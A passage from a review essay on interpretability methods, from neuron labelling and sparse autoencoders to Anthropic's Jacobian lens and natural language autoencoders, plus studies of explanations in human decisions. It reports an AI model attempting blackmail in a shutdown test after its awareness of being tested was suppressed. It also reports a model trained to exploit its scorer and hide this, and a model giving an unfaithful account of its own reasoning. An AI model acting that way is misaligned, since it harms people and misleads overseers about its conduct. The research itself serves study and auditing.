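But these groups explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers for 3.3%. Some of the remaining predictions may depend on small groups that the search missed, and others may depend on too many neurons for any small group to explain.

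Another way to estimate the size of the problem is to count how many neurons a model needs for all its predictions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of these groups. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations per layer in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

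inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each had to keep for every token to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher.

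| Family | Parameters in smallest and largest models | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one label per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels for the 286,000 neurons involved in producing one token. Most questions about a model require less reading, since that count includes every neuron that helps with spelling, grammar or anything else. Still, labels probably won't make a large model's behaviour readable without software to select the relevant ones.

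The mixture-of-experts result also looks less impressive when the whole model is counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this expert included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, although a better selection would need only 12%. The mixture-of-experts design may also contribute to the result, since Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in these models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models.

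An average error can also hide rare failures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of test prompts matters because one purpose of interpretability research is to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unusual situations. A neuron that is unimportant in ordinary text could be essential in a situation that no test included, much as term 3,000 in the hospital readmission model might matter for only a few patients.

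Even with an accurate label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a running total of only 4,096 numbers, so the outputs must overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this running total but not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while superposition still makes the connections between them hard to trace.

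Incomplete explanations of neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

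### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret by forcing it to use fewer connections. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight had to be zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers could follow the whole circuit for this task. Neurons in an early layer detected the opening mark and its type, and a later attention step copied the type to the point where the text ended. But these networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same ability.

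Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted the activations instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer network on short children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for each token. A language model then described individual neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for this network and 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

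The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives the word "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons are enough to produce 95% of that probability, and switching them off removes about 80% of it. Some respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and others favour particular verbs. When the researchers pushed the hunger neuron strongly in the opposite direction, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

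This readability required extra neurons, with the sparse network having eight times as many as the ordinary network that predicted equally well. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same error. That increase seems practical, since mixture-of-experts models already have many neurons that are inactive for any given token. But the estimate comes from tiny networks trained only on children's stories, and a model that also has to write software might need far more.

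Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer with fewer neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse one. The superposition hypothesis predicts this for a network with more features than neurons, and it is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's finding that small networks just learn broader concepts. But the ordinary layer had to reproduce features that another network had already learned, whereas Cammarata's small networks could learn features that suited their size.

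## Claude: reading a language model's internal states in words

Anthropic's researchers have built tools that translate a finished Claude model's activations into labelled features, diagrams, lists of words or whole sentences, rather than training the model to have readable neurons. Most of these tools work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In this section, "the model's state" means the long list of numbers in the residual stream at a given token.

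### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One half of the network, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

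loss = (activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × total strength of the features

Like CORELS, the program is penalised for both errors and complexity. Without the complexity penalty, it couldn't choose between explanations that fit equally well. In the cat, car and boat example from the previous section, a cat and a car with strengths of 1 each give activations of 0.50 and 0.87. A cat and a car with strengths of 2 each and a boat with a strength of 1 give the same activations, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Training favours the combination without the boat because its total strength is 2 instead of 5.

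Training doesn't name the features, so people or language models have to label them, as they do neurons.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The result raised hopes that researchers could list all of a model's concepts.

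The inventory was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The features also depended on the size of the autoencoder. One San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to eleven narrower features in the largest, and the method doesn't determine which division is right.

David Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem, which they called absorption. A feature may respond to most words that begin with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. The label "begins with S" then looks correct but fails on "short" without warning. Features can also change from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights, and in one large example only about 30% of the features appeared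 in both. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and features that never activate as failures.

Sparse autoencoders also did poorly against simpler tools. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, and the features gave no consistent advantage, even with scarce data or wrong labels. A Google DeepMind team found that simple probes detected harmful requests better, and it made autoencoders a lower priority. These tests looked for known concepts, but an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

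### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead to one particular output. They made them for Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons. It has 30 million sparse features, which read the state at one layer and imitate the neurons' output at that layer and later ones.
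2. They ran Claude on a prompt and recorded where each attention step looked. They kept those attention patterns fixed in the replacement model.
3. They added a correction at each layer for whatever the features got wrong, so that the replacement model gave exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later one. Because the attention patterns were fixed, each contribution was a simple multiplication.
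5. They deleted the weak links, grouped similar features and labelled the groups.

In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement without corrections produced the same next token as the original only about half the time. With corrections, a graph can therefore match the output perfectly even though some of the calculation runs through parts that nobody can read. So the researchers also suppressed features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

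The best-known graph shows Claude adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get about 92. The other combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. The last-digit path adds modulo 10, but here the model seems to have memorised a table of digit pairs. The same digit features were active in quite different text, such as citations where Claude had to add to work out a year.

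When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, like the lender's letter. MYCIN generated its explanations from the rule it was executing, but Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human text and to do arithmetic by predicting answers. Its training didn't require its explanations to match its actual method.

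Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't show why Claude attended to one word rather than another, which may be the most important step in some answers.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool that requires less computation and produces a ranked list of words. It estimates which tokens an internal state makes Claude more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

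A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, each entry gives the effect of a slight increase in one number in the state at an intermediate layer on one number in the state at the last layer. The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand passages, covering effects on the same token position and all later ones, and averaged them:

J = average of ∂(state at the last layer) / ∂(state at this layer)

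To read a new state, the researchers multiply it by J and apply Claude's final step, which converts a last-layer state into a score for every token. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list.

The averaging separates what a state generally makes Claude likely to say from its effect in one context. Suppose a slight push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three passages. It raises the score of "eight" by 3 in a passage about legs and has no effect in the other two. The averages are 2 and 1, so the lens ranks "spider" first. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the intermediate state. It works well in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, where the model uses the numbers differently.

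In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49.

Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be made by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Splitting a state into lens vectors is much like using a sparse autoencoder, except that the features are the tokens in Claude's vocabulary instead of learned features. The J-space part of a state never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

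### Swapping one word for another

To test whether Claude uses this small part, the researchers swapped words in it. They measured how strongly the state pointed towards "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

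Swapping the two animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the two answers, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal before it retrieves the number. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained a trace of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. Without using the lens, they averaged activations to find a direction for each hidden concept, then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also held the J-space fixed.

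Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a case in which a single swap of France for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In the full results, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't detect.

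Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
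| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. Claude must have information about the language to continue the text in Spanish, but that information evidently takes another route.

### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They left in any word among Claude's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply be blocking the answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

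Claude remained fluent and did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and at judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising grammatical sentences, finding an answer in a passage and picking the odd one out. But its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero. Its scores for translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

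School mathematics problems fell in between. Claude did much better on them when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

The researchers interpret the overall pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the boundary is hard to draw. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space, yet performance on trivia questions suffered. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

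The lens also shows content that a model leaves out of its output. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while Claude was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. After the removal, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

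That result suggests that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, though it still refused in 93% of the altered runs. Neel Nanda, one of the experts Anthropic invited to review the work, offers a more mundane explanation. Removing the vectors may simply have stopped Claude from writing words such as "test", and their absence could have changed the rest of its reasoning. This objection applies less to the spider swap, because Claude never writes the intermediate word.

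### Limits of the lens and the invited reviews

The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two words that the reader has to connect. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to guess that the legs belong to the spider. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that words can express or the lens fails to read them. Some lists in later layers make no sense either.

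The study's title refers to global workspace theory, the idea that people become conscious of information when a limited shared workspace makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, wrote one of the reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They call the finding a landmark but raise two doubts. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the draft they first read hadn't shown that the same happens in the model. The estimate of 25 active concepts also seemed high to them, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory.

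Anthropic ran further experiments in response. When they fed Claude an artificial mixture of two country names, early layers represented both countries in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the state shifted towards one country or the other. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point. Both results make the J-space a closer match to the theory, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble human limits. They also compare Claude's false account of how it adds numbers with experiments in which people invent explanations for their own choices.

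In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found. They remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, and they question parts of the case for a workspace.

Nanda's review focuses on whether the lens works. His team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer, using only 25 passages to calculate the average. This makes it unlikely that the lens works only on Claude. He considers the lens useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

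### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't express a thought such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe a state in full sentences. The method, which Anthropic published two months before the lens, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

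1. The researchers record Claude's state at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original state.

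The score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt state)² / (distance of the original from the average state)²

with both squared terms averaged over many states. A reconstructor that always gave the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the source text written by another Claude model. That gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

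The score doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code, for example one that uses the order of the sentences to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in a description, rewording it or translating it into French. The score dropped only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

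An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the method helped explain why. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

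In another case, a user asked Claude to do a calculation with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91", already active while Claude read the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The two methods work very differently, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

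Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Another AI model acted as auditor and tried to identify the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the descriptions, but without the data that had taught the model its motive, succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

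Its success also depended on the choice of layer. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, the descriptions mentioned specific habits but not the hidden motive.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false claims. For a prompt that asked only for a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

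The reconstructor is only of limited use for catching false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually reduced the score more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can also draw conclusions that the original state didn't contain. A linear probe has far less capacity to do this.

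The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each state it describes, which limits how many descriptions researchers can compare. Covering every token is impractical in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Anyone with the original text can check a claim about a white jacket, but there is no such record for checking whether Claude suspects a test or plans a rhyme. A high reconstruction score shows only that the description identifies the state, so researchers have to test these claims by changing the state and seeing what happens.

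Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing the descriptions. In the carrot couplet, Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt a state from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's state at the end of the first line. Claude then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in garbled lines. Part of the effect may have come from simply making the word "mouse" more likely.

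A second edit avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system's instructions implied a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's internal state and made the corresponding change to the state itself. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any number to output. This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, but small changes to the prompt could also reverse the original behaviour.

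The researchers also rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, and the descriptions then tended to mention testing less often. When they pushed Claude's state in a direction associated with being tested, the descriptions mentioned testing more. So the measure changes as expected, but it doesn't show how strong Claude's suspicion is. The researchers counted a conversation as suspicious if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, and a different cut-off would have given different percentages.

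Even successful interventions leave most of the computation undescribed. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that Claude uses the animal to find the number of legs, but not how it finds the number. Other calculations may never appear in words. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens during this task, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where Claude ended the line. When they asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Someone reading only the lens during the first task would have concluded that Claude wasn't counting.

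## What the ten cases share and where they differ

People understood something in all ten cases, but they could follow the whole model in only a few.

| Case | Source of the model | Form | Method of interpretation | Test of faithfulness | Who understood what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Medical experts | About 500 if-then rules | Printing the rules in use | Little needed: the printed rule is the one that ran | Doctors: single steps. Specialists: often the reasons too |
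| Rearrest (CORELS) | Court records | List of three rules | Reading it | Little needed: the list is the model | Anyone: the whole list, but not whether the arrests were biased |
| Pneumonia risk | Patient records, with possible edits by doctors | 46 curves and 10 grids | Reading the curves | Little needed: the points add up to the prediction | Researchers and two doctors: each term, but not its causes |
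| Animal and human choices | Records of choices, with code by a language model | Short programs | Reading, simplifying and deleting code | Rescoring altered code; checking its predictions against the records | Researchers: the simpler programs, but not the minds they imitate |
| Credit scoring | Past loans | Scorecard or opaque score | LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals | Rerunning the model on changed applications | Applicants: at most the reasons for their own refusal |
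| Modular addition | Number pairs with answers | Waves in a small transformer | Fourier transform, study of the weights | Removing frequencies, replacing neurons, proofs | Researchers: nearly the whole algorithm |
| Othello and orbits | Lists of moves, simulated planets | Activations of transformers | Probes, equation search | Editing the board inside the network; new tasks | Researchers: the stored board and some local rules, but no law of gravity |
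| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Network plus search | Probes, concept directions | Predicting its moves in new positions | Researchers: familiar concepts. Grandmasters: perhaps a few new ones, without words for them |
| InceptionV1 and successors | Photographs; later, text | Neurons | Strongest examples, synthetic images, written labels | Replacing activations; switching neurons off | Researchers: many neurons, few whole behaviours |
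| Claude | Mostly text | Activations of a large transformer | Features, graphs, word lists, sentences | Swapping or suppressing internal states | Researchers: some steps behind some answers |

### Where the vocabulary came from

In four of the cases, people chose the terms before anyone built the model. MYCIN's rules concern organisms, the CORELS list concerns age and prior offences, and the inputs to the pneumonia and credit models have ordinary names. A reader can still misjudge a term, such as a certainty factor or a heart rate recorded as zero, but has a starting point for understanding the model. The programs that predict choices are almost as easy to understand, because the language model that wrote them had learned psychologists' vocabulary from human text.

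In the other five cases, researchers had to find the terms inside a network, and they got furthest where suitable terms already existed. Researchers studying modular addition could use mathematicians' complete theory of waves. In Othello, the researchers knew the board and only had to change the labels from colours to "mine" and "yours". Chess players' concepts fitted AlphaZero's early layers better than its last ones. Nobody has a comparable list of terms for everything that can appear in a photograph or a text.

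A program can propose the terms instead. In an experiment with 481 people, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether such terms are easier to recognise than single neurons. They used two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and worked as follows:

1. They picked 80 neurons from each network and found the 300 photographs that activated each neuron most.
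2. A program split the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those photographs into ten patterns, which the researchers call dictionary elements. It does a similar job to a sparse autoencoder but can only add patterns together, never subtract them.
3. The researchers kept the pattern that was most often the strongest, as a counterpart to the neuron.
4. They showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated the neuron or the pattern, and nine for contrast. Participants then chose which of two new photographs matched the strongly activating set.

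Guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Neurons | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar subjects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the condition on subjects because the original task had a shortcut. If all the contrast photographs showed monkeys, for example, a participant could choose the new photograph without a monkey and never notice what the others had in common. The researchers think the condition only partly removed this shortcut.

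If participants always either saw what the photographs had in common or guessed, the middle row implies that they saw it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with patterns. Patterns have a clear advantage, but neurons are far from meaningless, even in networks from the mid-2010s. Cammarata's more optimistic claims are about newer designs, which this experiment didn't test. The experiment also used only photographs that activated a neuron or pattern strongly, and it tested only recognition, so someone could match photographs of stripes perfectly without knowing what the network does with stripes.

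### The whole model or its parts

A patient reader can work through the three-rule list, a traditional scorecard or the simplest choice programs from input to output, so these models meet Lipton's strictest standard of transparency. With MYCIN or the pneumonia model, a reader can follow any one case but can't keep the whole model in mind.

For understanding a system, how its parts combine matters more than how many it has. The pneumonia model adds its terms together, so anyone who understands a term knows how it affects the score. MYCIN's rules called on one another, so people could understand each rule without understanding the program's strategy.

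*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general requirement. An interpretation should consist of parts that people can describe individually and that together make up the whole. If researchers divide a model in the wrong places, they can describe every part correctly and still not explain the model's overall behaviour. On this view, decision trees and linear models count as transparent because their explicit structure already shows how to divide them.

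Researchers have to discover how a neural network divides into parts, and its layers are not a reliable guide because one mechanism can run through several of them. This is one reason that having good labels for most neurons in a language model hasn't let researchers explain most of its behaviour.

### The model itself or a second object

MYCIN's printed rules, the CORELS list and the table of pneumonia points come directly from the model, so they can't misrepresent its calculation. In the other cases, the explanation is usually something separate from the model, such as a SHAP value, a formula, a probe, a label or a sentence, and it can be wrong.

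Gauderis and colleagues distinguish two ways for such an explanation to be right. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's too. The clock formula for modular addition predicts the outputs very well but is probably wrong about a step. Researchers have compared the choice programs only with behaviour, so they don't know whether the programs' steps match anything in an animal's brain. In Othello-GPT and Claude, researchers have tested intermediate steps by editing them, but only the steps they thought to edit.

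Readers can't be expected to tell whether an explanation is faithful, and longer explanations may persuade them more, even though length is no evidence of faithfulness. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, then saw a language model's classification with an explanation and could change their answer. They changed 19.9% of their decisions after detailed explanations and 7.5% after brief ones.

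### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

The best evidence on whether readable models help their users comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people, who estimated apartment sale prices with help from a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

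The two-fact model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see these weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

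The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which made it far too high. People who could see the weights had the information needed to see why, yet they corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't see them.

This happened again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they encountered the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

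Too much detail also made the model's output harder to predict. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights were worse at simulating the model than any other group, including those who saw no weights, even though they had every number they needed on the screen. A model with fewer than ten weights can therefore pass Lipton's test in principle but fail it with ordinary users, who are unlikely to do the multiplication.

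The researchers, by contrast, chose the strange apartment because they had read the weights and could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in a similar way, by inspecting a model without time pressure for anything that looked wrong. Readability seems to help people auditing a model more than people using it to decide the next case. For a hospital, relying on each doctor to notice a bad curve during a consultation is therefore less promising than having someone audit the model.

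These were lay people working with one kind of model on one task, so specialists might do better, which the pneumonia study didn't test.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations have had mixed results in experiments where people make decisions with AI. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 74 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations didn't solve the problem.

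*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same studies and separated out those in which participants were given the right answer after each case. It measured the results by Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive value means the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

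| Studies with AI explanations | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on right answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on right answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could help people learn to recognize when an explanation accompanies a wrong answer. But the positive estimate comes from few results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so another difference between them may explain the gap. The negative figure doesn't prove that explanations do harm either, because it compares the person and AI together with whichever performs better alone, not with the same pair working without explanations.

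If feedback matters, it will be hard to provide in lending or pneumonia care, because nobody sees how the opposite decision would have turned out.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the more direct comparison, a small study in which nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 days when they saw a network's prediction, a large improvement (1.47 standard deviations). In a final round, they also saw which parts of earlier scans the network had matched, an explanation similar to those from the Rudin group's image networks. The error fell further to 14.3 days, but this change of 0.26 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

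Ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit, and practice could account for some of the small gain. Some clinicians got worse, although the average improved. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would improve. The network alone was off by only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

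*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a similar result for expert dermatologists, who benefited no more from AI advice with explanations than from the advice alone. Combining independent human and AI judgements, however, increased accuracy by three percentage points.

Explanations clearly helped in one much larger experiment. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, had 4,302 lay people judge whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw the words on which it was based. At least three people judged each sentence, and the researchers counted the majority answer. The benefit was concentrated in sentences that most people got wrong without AI:

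| AI's answer | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The lower row is more interesting because explanations of wrong answers led people to the right answers. Some of those explanations cited words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of disease, which a reader can see is odd without medical training. The explanations were useful because people could check them against something they already knew, as doctors could with the asthma curve. But a sonographer has no obvious way to check whether two patches of an ultrasound image are similar for a good reason.

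Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a mathematical reason not to expect too much. Let R be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with certain information. If a program computes the explanation from the facts of a case and the model's prediction, then

R(facts, prediction, explanation) = R(facts, prediction)

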